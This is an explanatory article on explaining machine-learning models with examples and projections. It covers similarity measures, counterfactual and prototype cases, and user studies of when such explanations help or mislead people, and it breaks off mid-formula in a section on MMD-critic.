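# Explaining AI models with examples and projections: how the methods work, and when they help or mislead people

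## What explanations by example and projections are, and what it means to understand a model

Explanations by example and projections both show people something about a machine-learning model that is too large to read. An explanation by example is one or more cases from the data, such as the training images that most resemble a new image. A projection is a plot, usually two-dimensional, in which each point stands for one case and is positioned using numbers from inside the model. Both are *post hoc* explanations, which means people make them after the model has been trained and without changing it. Developers use them to look for faults, and designers of decision aids show them to people who have never trained a model.

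### A classifier that reads digits

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, ran two experiments with a program that reads handwritten digits, a convenient example because almost anyone can check its answers. The program is a convolutional neural network, a type of model common in image processing. Its *training data* come from MNIST, a public collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, each labeled with the digit it shows. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Given a new image, the network computes a score for each of the ten digits, and its *prediction* is the digit with the highest score. About 99% of these predictions are right.

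Between the pixels and the scores lie several layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into another list, and the list that a layer computes for an image is the *representation* of the image at that layer. A representation of 100 numbers is a point in a space of 100 dimensions, so any two images have a *distance* in that space. A common measure is the straight-line one:

d(x, y) = √[(h₁(x) − h₁(y))² + … + (hₙ(x) − hₙ(y))²]

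Here hᵢ(x) is the i-th number in the representation of image x. This distance can differ a lot from the distance between the images themselves. Shifting a 6 two pixels to the left changes many of its pixels, but a well-trained network may compute nearly the same representation for it. The *query* is the case whose prediction someone wants explained, and its *nearest neighbour* is the stored case at the smallest distance from it.

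The *decision boundary* between two digits is the set of points where their scores tie and no other digit scores higher. The network outputs "6" on one side of the boundary between 6 and 0, and "0" on the other. Two images can lie very close together on opposite sides, so a near neighbour of the query can get a different prediction.

In one explanation by example, Ford and colleagues showed participants a handwritten 6 that a network had misclassified as a 0. Beside it were its three nearest neighbours from the training set, which were zeros that look rather like sixes. A projection of the same network might draw several thousand images as dots, coloured by label, with the misclassified 6 as a stray dot at the edge of the cluster of zeros.

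Neither display reproduces the calculation behind the "0". Once trained, the network calculates its answer from its parameters, without using the training images. A separate search finds the three zeros.

### Where the two sit among other explanations

Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton complained that researchers used "interpretable" for several different properties, which he grouped under two questions. The first is how the model works, and a model is *transparent* if a person can answer this question. Lipton distinguished three levels of transparency. A person may be able to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, each part may have an intuitive meaning, or the training procedure may have provable properties. The second question is what else we can learn from the model. Post hoc explanations address this question,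 and they include explanations in words, visualisations, local explanations of a single prediction, and explanations by example.

Lipton used "explanation by example" to mean reporting a prediction together with the cases nearest to the query in the model's hidden layers, an idea he credited to a 1999 paper by Caruana and colleagues. He compared this to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment. His examples of visualisation included t-SNE, a technique that draws high-dimensional representations in two dimensions so that nearby points are likely to appear close together.

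In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) kept Lipton's division and expanded the post hoc side to six families. They added feature relevance and simplification, which builds a simpler model that imitates the first. They describe explanations by example as mainly extracting representative cases that "grasp the inner relationships and correlations found by the model". They also note that many visualisation methods come with dimensionality reduction, which turns hundreds of numbers per case into two or three. Their definition of explainability includes the audience, since details that make a model's functioning clear to one group may not help another.

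The same survey points out that a model discovers only correlations in its data. Suppose most of the zeros in a training set came from people with thick pens. Thick strokes might then bring a 6 close to the zeros. A viewer shown the 6's neighbours would see a row of thick zeros, but wouldn't learn from them that the thickness had mattered.

*Feature attribution*, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call feature relevance, scores the parts of the query itself. For an image, the result is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most. The map is usually computed from the gradient of a class's score with respect to the pixels, which measures how fast the score for "0", for example, would change if each pixel became slightly darker. Such a map holds only locally, and Lipton warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different one. Still, a saliency map of the misread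 6 would mark some region of the digit, whereas the three neighbours are whole images, so the viewer has to guess which resemblance mattered.

Models that are transparent by design need no separate explanation, at least in principle. Examples include a formula that prices an apartment from its floor area and number of bathrooms, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives the query whatever label most of its neighbours have. The neighbours are the actual reason for the classifier's output, whereas for the digit network they are only evidence about the reason. Even models of these kinds become less transparent as they grow. Lipton argued that a linear formula with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

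Both works also make a claim about people that neither tested. Lipton cautioned against blindly embracing post hoc explanations, especially when designers tune them to please, because the algorithm may then, deliberately or not, produce "misleading but plausible" explanations. He compared this to hiring and college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised discrimination. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues called visualisation the most suitable way to introduce complex interactions among variables to people unfamiliar with modelling. They cited no user study there, and elsewhere in the survey they conceded that it is hard to measure clearly how much interpretability visualisation adds.

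The two claims are compatible, because a picture may be both the easiest explanation for a newcomer to take in and the easiest to misread. Testing this requires experiments on people, which are scarce. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested human involvement in an evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, ran a human study of some form. A keyword search will miss some studies, but even if it missed four out of five, the share would stay below 4%.

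### Three tests of understanding, and two ratings that are not tests

Experimenters need more than one measure of an explanation. An explanation can be true of the model and still teach a person nothing, and even someone who fully understands the explanation may judge the model no better than before.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines *forward simulation* as a test in which people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For the 6 that the model misread as a 0, the right answer is "0". A high score is evidence about both the explanation and the person, so *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats the test as bearing on both faithfulness and intelligibility. A low score is harder to interpret because either the explanation or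 the person could be at fault.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) points out that many explanations in the original design reveal the output participants are asked to predict. If an explanation shows three neighbours that are all labelled "0", a participant can copy the label and score full marks without knowing anything about the network. A fairer test shows participants explanations for some cases and asks them to predict the network's output on others.

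The second measure is whether people *spot the model's errors*. People who can predict a model don't necessarily notice when it goes wrong, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The experimenters defined simulation error as |m − u|, where m is the model's prediction and u is the participant's guess at it.

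In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the visible two-feature model produced the lowest simulation error. But on ordinary apartments, its users followed the predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. When the model overpriced an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the coefficients corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment with scaled-down prices gave the same pattern. In the fourth experiment, a note flagging the odd apartments as outliers nearly eliminated the difference, which fits the experimenters' suspicion that the visible coefficients had overloaded people. These experiments studied transparent models, without examples or projections, so the size of the effect does not carry over to those methods, but the two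 abilities still need to be measured separately.

The third measure, *appropriate reliance*, is whether people follow the model when it is right and reject its output when it is wrong. For the misread 6, that means writing down "6" after seeing the "0" and its three neighbours. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and criticised common shortcuts such as using accuracy or agreement with the model. A person who accepts everything the digit classifier outputs will be right about 99% of the time without distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones. Agreement doesn't establish reliance either, because the person might have given the same answer alone.

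For this reason 20 of the 22 studies used a procedure in two steps, in which people answer, see the model's advice and then answer again. Ten of the studies computed relative AI reliance and nine computed relative self-reliance, both of which come from the cases where the first answer and the advice conflict:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
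- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Many experiments also ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation or how much they trust the model. These ratings measure a feeling, and for the misread 6 there is no correct rating to compare them with. Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a common questionnaire, measures the degree to which users "feel that they understand". In the user study in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (2021), 87.8% of participants agreed that a visualisation was satisfying and that they understood what it showed, but only 34.1% agreed that it gave them all the information they needed to assess whether a prediction was trustworthy. Ratings can also miss effects. Ford and colleagues found that neighbours changed how people judged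 individual errors of the digit classifier but not their trust or satisfaction scores.

More trust is not always better. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues tested several feature-attribution charts on 818 people without machine-learning expertise. They measured comprehension with factual questions, such as whether the model would approve a given loan, and trust with ratings. For biased models, people with higher comprehension reported less trust, largely because they had noticed the bias. An evaluation that treated higher trust as success would therefore have given lower scores to the charts that helped people understand more.

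### Who counts as a non-specialist

Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, contrast data engineers with domain experts. The engineers read performance figures easily but lack deep knowledge of the field the model serves. The domain experts, such as clinicians, energy traders and road-safety managers, know the field but often have little grasp of the statistics.

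The difference matters a great deal for explanations by example, because viewers use domain knowledge to check them. Ford and colleagues recruited their participants online, and most probably knew little about neural networks, but all of them could read digits and see that the 6 was a 6. Someone without medical training who sees a scan beside three similar scans marked "benign" can't check the explanation this way, so results from digits may be a poor guide to how that person would do. Raees and Papangelis found the opposite problem in their review, where 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise.

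### When an explanation misleads

An explanation *misleads* a person when it makes them more confident of something false about the model or its output than they would be without it. An experiment to test for this therefore needs a comparison group of similar people who do not see the explanation.

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "misleading" more narrowly. Its typology calls an explanation misleading only when the model's prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful to the model. Failures that arise from people's own inferences, such as believing they understand more than they do, belong to other categories. This typology suits engineers who want to know what to repair, but it is less suited to studying human judgement, because an explanation can be entirely faithful and still leave someone with a false belief.

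Suppose that the three zeros really are the misread 6's nearest neighbours in the network's representation. A viewer who becomes surer that the network will output "0" has learnt something true. A viewer who becomes surer that the digit *is* a zero has become more confident in a false belief about the output, and one who concludes that the network looked up those three images and copied their label has a false belief about the model. The definition also covers small shifts. If a participant was certain that the "0" was an error but is only fairly certain after seeing the neighbours, the explanation has slightly misled them, even though they still think the output was wrong.

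## Similar and contrasting cases: similar according to what?

A search found the three zeros shown beside the misread 6, and someone had to decide what "similar" would mean in that search. A designer chooses a space in which every case is a point, and then a way to measure distance in that space. A program ranks the training cases by their distance from the query, and the display shows the first few. The ranking is routine, although it becomes slow for very large datasets. The designer's two choices determine which cases people see, but the display doesn't show what those choices were.

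### One query with two nearest neighbours

Suppose a model receives two features and uses only the first. The query is at (0, 0), and the training set contains two cases, A at (0.1, 5) and B at (1, 0). In input space, the straight-line distance from the query is √(0.1² + 5²) ≈ 5.001 for A and 1 for B, so B is the nearest neighbour. But only the difference in the first feature can affect the model's output, and that difference is 0.1 for A and 1 for B. For this model, B is ten times further from the query than A. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, show the same reversal in a figure where stretching the axis of the more important feature changes which case is nearest.

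Writing ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), the distance in input space between cases x and x′ is

d_input(x, x′) = ‖x − x′‖

The model doesn't appear in this formula. Two different models trained on the same data would get identical "explanations" from it. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed using the trained model itself as the distance metric. For a neural network, this is the familiar distance between representations, taken at the last hidden layer, the one just before the output:

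d_hidden(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

Their network predicted deaths from pneumonia, so the retrieved cases were earlier patients. They reported no user trials, and few detailed results.

A representation can still contain information that the output ignores. If the toy model's last hidden layer just copied both features and the output were the first copy, the second feature would have no effect on the output. It would still contribute fully to d_hidden, making B the nearest case again. Training tends to produce layers that separate the classes, but it isn't guaranteed to remove all irrelevant information.

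Another approach stays in input space and weights each feature by its importance to the model:

d_weights(x, x′) = √[w₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²]

Shin and colleagues developed one way to obtain the weights, called *sensitivity*, around 1999. A program sets one feature to zero in each training case and records how much the network's output changes. The feature's weight is the average size of that change. In the toy model, changing the second feature doesn't affect the output, so its weight is zero.

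These weights are *global*, the same for every query, which is a problem if a feature matters in some regions and not in others. Nugent and Cunningham's example is a network that predicts blood alcohol after someone stops drinking. The level rises while the body absorbs the alcohol and then falls, so no single weight describes the effect of time. They therefore computed *local* weights for each query. Their program changes the query's features one at a time, gets the network's output for each artificial case, and fits a linear formula that gives more influence to artificial cases close to the query. The sizes of the coefficients then serve as weights in a search through the real training cases. The method has a weakness at the peak of the curve, where the slope is close to zero. Time gets almost no weight there, so the search could return people tested hours earlier or later.

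The last measure compares attribution maps. If c(x) lists how much each feature of case x contributed to the output, then

d_COLE(x, x′) = ‖c(x) − c(x′)‖

*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) introduced Contributions Oriented Local Explanations (COLE). Two cases are close under COLE if the same features contributed similar amounts to both outputs. If the toy model's output is twice the first feature, the contributions are (0, 0) for the query, (0.2, 0) for A and (2, 0) for B.

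| Measure in the toy case | Query to A | Query to B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input space | 5.001 | 1 | B |
| Hidden layer that copies both features | 5.001 | 1 | B |
| Feature weights of 1 and 0 | 0.1 | 1 | A |
| Contributions (COLE) | 0.2 | 2 | A |

COLE can only be as good as the attribution maps it compares. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of explanations that use real rather than generated cases, notes that researchers have questioned whether attribution methods capture what happens inside a deep network. The survey found no agreement in the literature on which measure is best.

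### Twin systems

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, use the term *twin system* for a neural network paired with a case-based reasoning system, a program that handles a new problem by retrieving similar past ones. Both use the same dataset but run separately. The network makes the prediction, and its twin uses weights extracted from the network to retrieve cases that explain it. If the network prices a house, the twin finds houses with similar values for the features the network relies on, and their prices serve as the explanation. A system in which the network only supplies features for the case retrieval doesn't count as a twin system, because the retrieved cases produce the prediction.

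Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and read 90 papers in full. They found 34 papers on true twins, which described 21 distinct systems. Fewer than five of the papers they examined adequately tested with users whether the cases made a model easier to interpret, a gap they called an embarrassment.

The tests without users compare the twin's neighbours with the network's predictions. Kenny and Keane tried several ways of weighting features and reported that COLE performed best. Local linear weights of the kind Nugent and Cunningham used did not do appreciably better than global ones such as sensitivity. A twin whose neighbours often disagree with the network is clearly a poor guide to it, but agreement is weaker evidence that a twin is a good guide. Two methods that each classify 99% of digits correctly must agree on at least 98% of them, however they classify them. A twin can therefore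 match the network's predictions and still retrieve cases that are similar in ways that had no effect on the network.

### Which measures pass basic checks

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 measures on image, text and tabular data. Nine of them came from combining three spaces (the input, the last hidden layer and all hidden layers together) with three formulas: straight-line distance, the dot product and the cosine. The dot product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine divides this by both lengths,

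cos(a, b) = ⟨a, b⟩ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

so that only direction counts.

The other five measures use gradients with respect to the model's parameters, whereas a saliency map uses gradients with respect to pixels. The *loss* for a case is a number that is large when the model gives the case's label a low probability, and training reduces it. The gradient of the loss describes how training on that case would change each parameter. Two cases are similar if training on them would change the parameters the same way. The query has no known label, so the calculation uses the label that the model predicts.

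Each measure had to pass three tests, which Hanawa and colleagues described as minimal requirements:

- *Model randomization.* Rank the training cases by similarity to a query, first with the trained model and then with an untrained one whose parameters are random. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the measure is not picking up much about the model.
- *Identical class.* The most similar training case should have the label that the model predicts for the query. Otherwise the explanation amounts to "this is a cat because it resembles this dog".
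- *Identical subclass.* Merge the original classes at random into two large ones and train a model on those. For a correctly classified query, the most similar case should come from the same original class. A frog is a poor reason for classifying a cat as an animal.

They ran each test ten times, with 500 queries each time. The last two columns below give average success rates.

| Measure | Passed model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
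|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, input | No | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Straight-line distance, last hidden layer | Yes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | No | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | No | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | Yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Input-space measures fail the first test because their rankings cannot change with the model. The distance that Caruana and colleagues proposed passes it and does well on classes, but on subclasses it is no better than comparing the raw inputs. This may be because the last layer mainly separates the classes the model must output and blurs the differences within them. The digit network could then tell sixes from zeros very well but still be poor at identifying which zero most resembles the query.

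The dot products and several of the gradient measures fail because they favor long vectors. If a query and a training case both have the vector (1, 0), their dot product is 1. A second training case at (10, 100) is almost perpendicular to the query, with a cosine of about 0.1, but its dot product with the query is 10, so it ranks first. Hanawa and colleagues saw this with photographs, where a few training images with very long gradients kept appearing as matches for queries of every class. Influence functions, which estimate how removing a training case would change the loss, have the same weakness when used to measure similarity.

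Only the cosine of gradients did well on all three tests, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. Its near-perfect class score is less impressive than it looks, because the label is part of the calculation. For a simple linear classifier, they showed that

cos(g, g′) = cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

where g is the gradient for a case and r is its *residual*, the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. A residual is negative or zero at the label and positive or zero everywhere else. Two cases with the same label therefore have residuals with matching signs, and cos(r, r′) cannot be negative, while for different labels it can be. The measure favours cases with the same label from the start. The subclass score is better evidence, since the residual alone was at chance level on that test.

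It is also debatable whether an explanation should always pass the class test. Hanawa and colleagues argue that people who see a cat explained by a dog will suspect an error and may disregard an accurate model. This is a claim about what people find convincing, but the experiments had no human participants. For the misread 6, the test requires the nearest case to be a zero, because the network predicted "0". A neighbour labelled 6 would fail, although it would be a useful warning that the network might be wrong. Poché and colleagues partly agree with Hanawa and colleagues, arguing that similar cases are meant to support a prediction and become confusing when the model classifies them differently. They propose taking the decision boundary into account and presenting contrasting cases as contrasts.

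### Rebuilding a query from known cases

A list of neighbours leaves open how well they cover the query. All three may lie on the same side of it, or the nearest may still be a long way off. SimplEx, a method from Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, instead tries to rebuild the query's representation as a mixture of known cases. The user picks the known cases, called the *corpus*, which need not be the training set. A doctor could use patients she has treated. SimplEx then looks for weights that bring the mixture

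ĥ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_C h_C

as close as possible to the query's representation h, where h₁ to h_C are the representations of the corpus cases. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

Suppose that a risk model represents three patients as P = (0, 0), Q = (4, 0) and R = (0, 2), and a new patient as (1, 1). The mixture ¼P + ¼Q + ½R gives exactly (1, 1). If the model's risk score is 10 times the first number plus 20 times the second, the three patients score 0, 40 and 40, and the same weights give ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 40 + ½ × 40 = 30, which is also the new patient's score. The match is not a coincidence. SimplEx requires the step from the last hidden layer to the output to be linear, so a mixture that reproduces the representation also reproduces the score. (In a classifier, this refers to the scores before the model turns them into probabilities.)

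Some queries can't be matched exactly by any mixture of corpus examples. A patient at (5, 0) is outside the triangle formed by P, Q and R, and the best mixture is Q alone, at a distance of 1. This distance, the *corpus residual*, is a warning that the corpus doesn't really cover the query. Ordinary neighbour lists don't give this warning unless they include distances and the viewer knows how to read them.

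Crabbé and colleagues tested the mixtures on a model trained with records of 240,486 American prostate cancer patients, using a corpus of 100 cases, and on MNIST digits with a corpus of 1,000. About five cases per query were enough to closely approximate both the representation and the output. Averaging the nearest neighbours was less accurate, and got worse as more neighbours were included. But if several corpus cases have similar representations, different mixtures may fit equally well, so a weight of 40% for one patient isn't necessarily a fact about the model.

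The choice of corpus also matters, as the experimenters showed by applying the American model to British patients, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. The residuals from an American corpus picked out British patients more reliably than the baseline methods did, although some patients from the two countries were too alike to separate. For one British patient the model had misclassified, the reconstruction from an American corpus used people with very similar features, all of whom the model had classified correctly. When the corpus was British, the most relevant person had also been misclassified. A doctor using the British corpus would therefore have had good reason to doubt the prediction, while one using the American corpus would have seen no cause for concern.

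Crabbé and colleagues chose that patient as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often a corpus provides such a warning. But the example shows why users should be able to see the classes and outcomes of retrieved cases, even when these conflict with the prediction.

### Cases on the other side, and cases just short of it

Counterfactual cases bring in disagreement deliberately. Poché and colleagues define them together with semi-factual cases. With f(x) for the class that the model predicts for x, and q for the query:

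Counterfactual(q) = the training case x with f(x) ≠ f(q) for which d(q, x) is smallest

Semi-factual(q) = the training case x with f(x) = f(q) for which d(q, x) is largest

The counterfactual case shows what the network would have classified differently. For the misread 6, it is the training image closest to the query that the network does not classify as "0", which may well be another 6. The semi-factual case shows that even if the image had looked like this, the answer would still have been "0". Both are *natural* cases, taken from the data. Other methods generate artificial ones, which can lie closer to the query but may not look like anything real. The definitions of counterfactual and semi-factual cases both depend on the distance d, so the difficulties already described apply to them too.

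The second definition can select an unhelpful semi-factual case. Imagine a model that predicts whether drivers are over the legal alcohol limit, and a query driver who has drunk 8 units. The training set contains four people who are alike in other respects. One drank 5 units and was under the limit. The others drank 6, 8.5 and 20 units and were over it, and the model classifies all four correctly. The counterfactual case is the person with 5 units. Under the formula, the semi-factual case is the person with 20 units, who is the furthest from the query in the same class. But it isn't very informative that a driver would still be over the limit after 20 units. The useful "even if" case is the person with 6 units, who is next to the decision boundary, where the illustration in the survey by Poché and colleagues places the semi-factual case. The formula needs a further condition, that the case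 lies in the direction of the boundary.

That condition leads to an older idea from case-based reasoning, the argument *a fortiori*, Latin for "with stronger reason". Nugent and Cunningham credit Doyle and colleagues (2004) with observing that the nearest case may not be the best one to show, and that cases between the query and the decision boundary are more convincing. In the example, the nearest case is the person with 8.5 units, but a sceptic could reply that the extra half unit made the difference. The person with 6 units avoids this objection, because if 6 units put someone over the limit, 8 units should do so all the more. A later article, *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009), likewise says that designers should choose cases for their usefulness as explanations, because just supplying the nearest neighbour has shortcomings.

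The argument depends on knowing which way a feature changes the outcome. Drinking more alcohol raises the blood alcohol level, but more time since the last drink can raise or lower it, depending on whether the body is still absorbing the alcohol. So if a driver who stopped drinking an hour ago is over the limit, it doesn't follow that one who stopped two hours ago is too. Such reversals are common in models with many interacting features, and a viewer who assumes a constant direction will confidently draw the wrong conclusion.

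An a fortiori case also serves a different purpose from a neighbour in the model's representation. Keane and Kenny repeat a distinction from the case-based reasoning literature between explaining how a system reached an answer and explaining why the answer is good. The person with 6 units helps explain why the answer is good, because the argument rests on that person's measured alcohol level and would work equally well if a human had made the prediction. This may be what someone needs to decide whether to accept an output. But a more convincing case is a benefit only when the prediction is right, and a designer who looks only for supporting cases will find some for many wrong predictions too. Showing the person with 5 units alongside the one with 6 is safer, because the pair shows roughly where the boundary lies and the viewer can judge how far the query is from it.

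### Red or round?

Even when the search finds the right cases, the viewer has to guess which resemblance mattered to the model, as with the thick-stroked zeros. In an example from Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person may think the model responded to the colour when it responded to the shape. Nugent and Cunningham raised the same problem for tables of data. They observed that a similarity measure can draw on a lot of expert knowledge, so a novice may not see why a case is relevant.

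The objection is serious because improving the distance measure cannot answer it. In the toy case, A is the correct neighbour. But someone shown the query at (0, 0) beside A at (0.1, 5) sees only the numbers, and the most obvious difference is in the second coordinate, which the model ignores. The viewer might decide that the search is broken, or that a difference of 5 must be small.

One answer is to *mark the parts that correspond*. Nugent and Cunningham's system uses its local weights to show the viewer which features mattered most for this prediction and whether each raised or lowered it. The direction matters because some features that two cases share may be evidence against the prediction. People who see only the nearest neighbour's values may count every match as evidence for the prediction.

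SimplEx does the marking for each corpus case. It starts from a neutral baseline input x⁰, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the corpus case xᶜ. Along the way it adds up how much each feature i shifts the representation h:

jᵢ = (xᵢᶜ − xᵢ⁰) ∫₀¹ (∂h/∂xᵢ) dt

The variable t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the corpus case, and the vector jᵢ is feature i's share of the total shift. SimplEx then measures how far jᵢ points towards the query's representation, and colours the feature blue if it moves the corpus case towards the query and red if it moves the case away. To check these scores on digits, Crabbé and colleagues blackened the highest-scoring pixels in every corpus image and rebuilt the queries. When they blackened only a few pixels, this damaged the mixtures more than blackening the pixels chosen by integrated gradients, a standard attribution method.

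Marks of this kind help when the competing explanations are in different parts of the image. If two photographs both contain a dog and a lawn, marking the dog shows which one mattered. Marks help much less with the red, round object, because its colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Contrasting cases are more useful here. If the model treats a green ball like the query but treats a red box differently, colour is an unlikely explanation. Real data seldom contain such pairs, which is one reason to construct the missing cases.

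### Tracing the difference one attribute at a time

The other reply is to start from a retrieved case and change it step by step until it matches the query. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from property valuation. Appraisers price a house by looking up recent sales of similar houses, called comparables, and adjusting each sale price for the differences.

Suppose a comparable sold for $500,000. It is 500 square feet smaller than the house in question and 3 miles closer to downtown. Suppose also that each additional 1,000 square feet adds $20,000 to a price and each additional mile from downtown takes off $5,000. Giving the comparable the extra space adds $10,000, and moving it 3 miles out subtracts $15,000:

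$500,000 + $10,000 − $15,000 = $495,000

(Zhang and colleagues print $505,000 for this example, which is an addition error.) The appraiser repeats this for several comparables and averages the results, giving closer matches more weight. Each adjustment is the dollar value of one difference, so nobody has to guess whether size or location mattered.

Fixed rates suit a linear model. For other models, Zhang and colleagues fit a *trace*, a chain of short linear pieces that leads from the comparable to the query through a series of hypothetical houses. The fitting minimises a weighted sum of five penalties. The first penalises the gap between the trace and the model's own predictions. The other four keep the trace readable by discouraging many changes in one step, repeated changes to the same attribute, reversals of direction, and steps of uneven size in dollars. These aims conflict, and when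 the experimenters increased the penalty on the number of changes, the traces became shorter but less faithful to the model.

In their modelling study, they predicted house prices using one to eight comparables. Traces came closest to both the model's predictions and the actual prices, followed by linear adjustments and then unadjusted comparables. People in their user study also estimated values more accurately with traces.

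One display in the paper starts with a comparable house that sold for $600,000 and adjusts its price in steps. Reducing the living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet takes off $76,800. Raising the condition from 3 to 4 adds $2,800, and moving the house from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from downtown adds $44,800. The total is about $571,000. The last step values a move of about 260 feet at almost $45,000. Anyone who knows the housing market would question that figure, which they would never have seen in a plain list of similar houses. But the display doesn't show whether the model's predictions really change that steeply with distance or the trace fits the model badly at that point.

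There is some reason to doubt that the trace fits the model. In the same display, the model predicts $554,400 for the comparable and $504,600 for the query, a drop of about $50,000, but the steps of the trace add up to a drop of about $29,000. For a second comparable, the model's predictions differ by about $125,000, and the trace accounts for only $48,000. The adjustments also start from actual sale prices rather than the model's predictions, so the final figure estimates what the house is worth, not what the model will output. The two adjusted prices average $620,000, well over $100,000 above the model's prediction. Someone who took that average for the model's prediction would be badly wrong, even though this method was the most faithful of those tested.

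The order of the steps also matters. Suppose a model prices houses at $100,000 × size × quality, and both numbers rise from 1 to 2. Changing size first adds $100,000, and then changing quality adds $200,000. In the opposite order, quality adds $100,000 and size adds $200,000. Both traces match the model at every step, but whichever attribute changes second appears to be worth more.

Tracing also needs attributes that someone can change separately. In a table of houses, you can change the value in one column and keep the others fixed. An image of a digit has only pixels, and changing a 6 into a 0 one pixel at a time produces a long series of smudged figures that no one would recognise as steps between the two.

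## Prototypes and criticisms: representative of the data or of the model?

Neighbours, contrasting cases and traces all start from a query. Someone who has just received a large set of images, or a classifier trained on them, may have no query in mind and want an overview instead. A program can give them one by showing a few *prototypes*, cases that each represent many others in a class or dataset, and some *criticisms*, cases that the prototypes represent badly. These cases can describe a dataset well, but whether they also reveal anything about a classifier depends on how the program selected them.

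### Representative, typical, average and nearest cases

In a hypothetical dataset of 20 cases with one feature each, nine have values close to 0, seven close to 50, and four close to 100. The *average* is about 37.5, and no case is close to it. A *typical* case lies in a crowded region, so the most typical ones are the nine near 0, but showing two of those would leave out the other two groups. The *nearest* case depends on the query. For a query at 90, it is one of the four near 100, even though that group is the smallest.

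Being *representative* is a property of a set of cases. The best pair here has one case near 0 and one near 50, because 16 of the 20 cases lie close to one or the other. A standard clustering method called *k-medoids* looks for such sets. It chooses the k real cases, forming a set S, for which this total distance is smallest:

Σᵢ min_{j∈S} d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each case adds only its distance to the closest member of S to the total. The pair near 0 and 50 gives a total of about 4 × 50 = 200, while the pair near 0 and 100 gives 7 × 50 = 350. Distant groups can distort the choice. If the four cases were near 500 instead of 100, leaving them out would make the total about 4 × 450 = 1,800, so one of the four would replace the case near 50.

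*SPOT* (Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra, 2021) showed that k-medoids is a special case of a method based on *optimal transport*, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move a quantity from one set of places to another. SPOT can draw its prototypes from one dataset to summarise another. It also gives each prototype a weight, equal to the share of the data assigned to it. In the example with values near 0, 50 and 100, the prototype near 0 gets 9/20 = 0.45. The one near 50 gets 0.55, because it is also the closest prototype to the four cases near 100. A viewer would learn that 55% of the data belong with the second prototype, but not that more than a third of those cases are far from it.

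### How MMD-critic selects cases

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argued that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset, and that people also need to see what the prototypes miss. Their method, MMD-critic, selects prototypes first, then criticisms.

It starts from a *kernel* k(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant γ. Because similarity cannot drop below 0, moving an already remote group further away gives it almost no extra influence, unlike in k-medoids.

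The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how much two collections differ under a given kernel. For n cases x and m prototypes z, its square is

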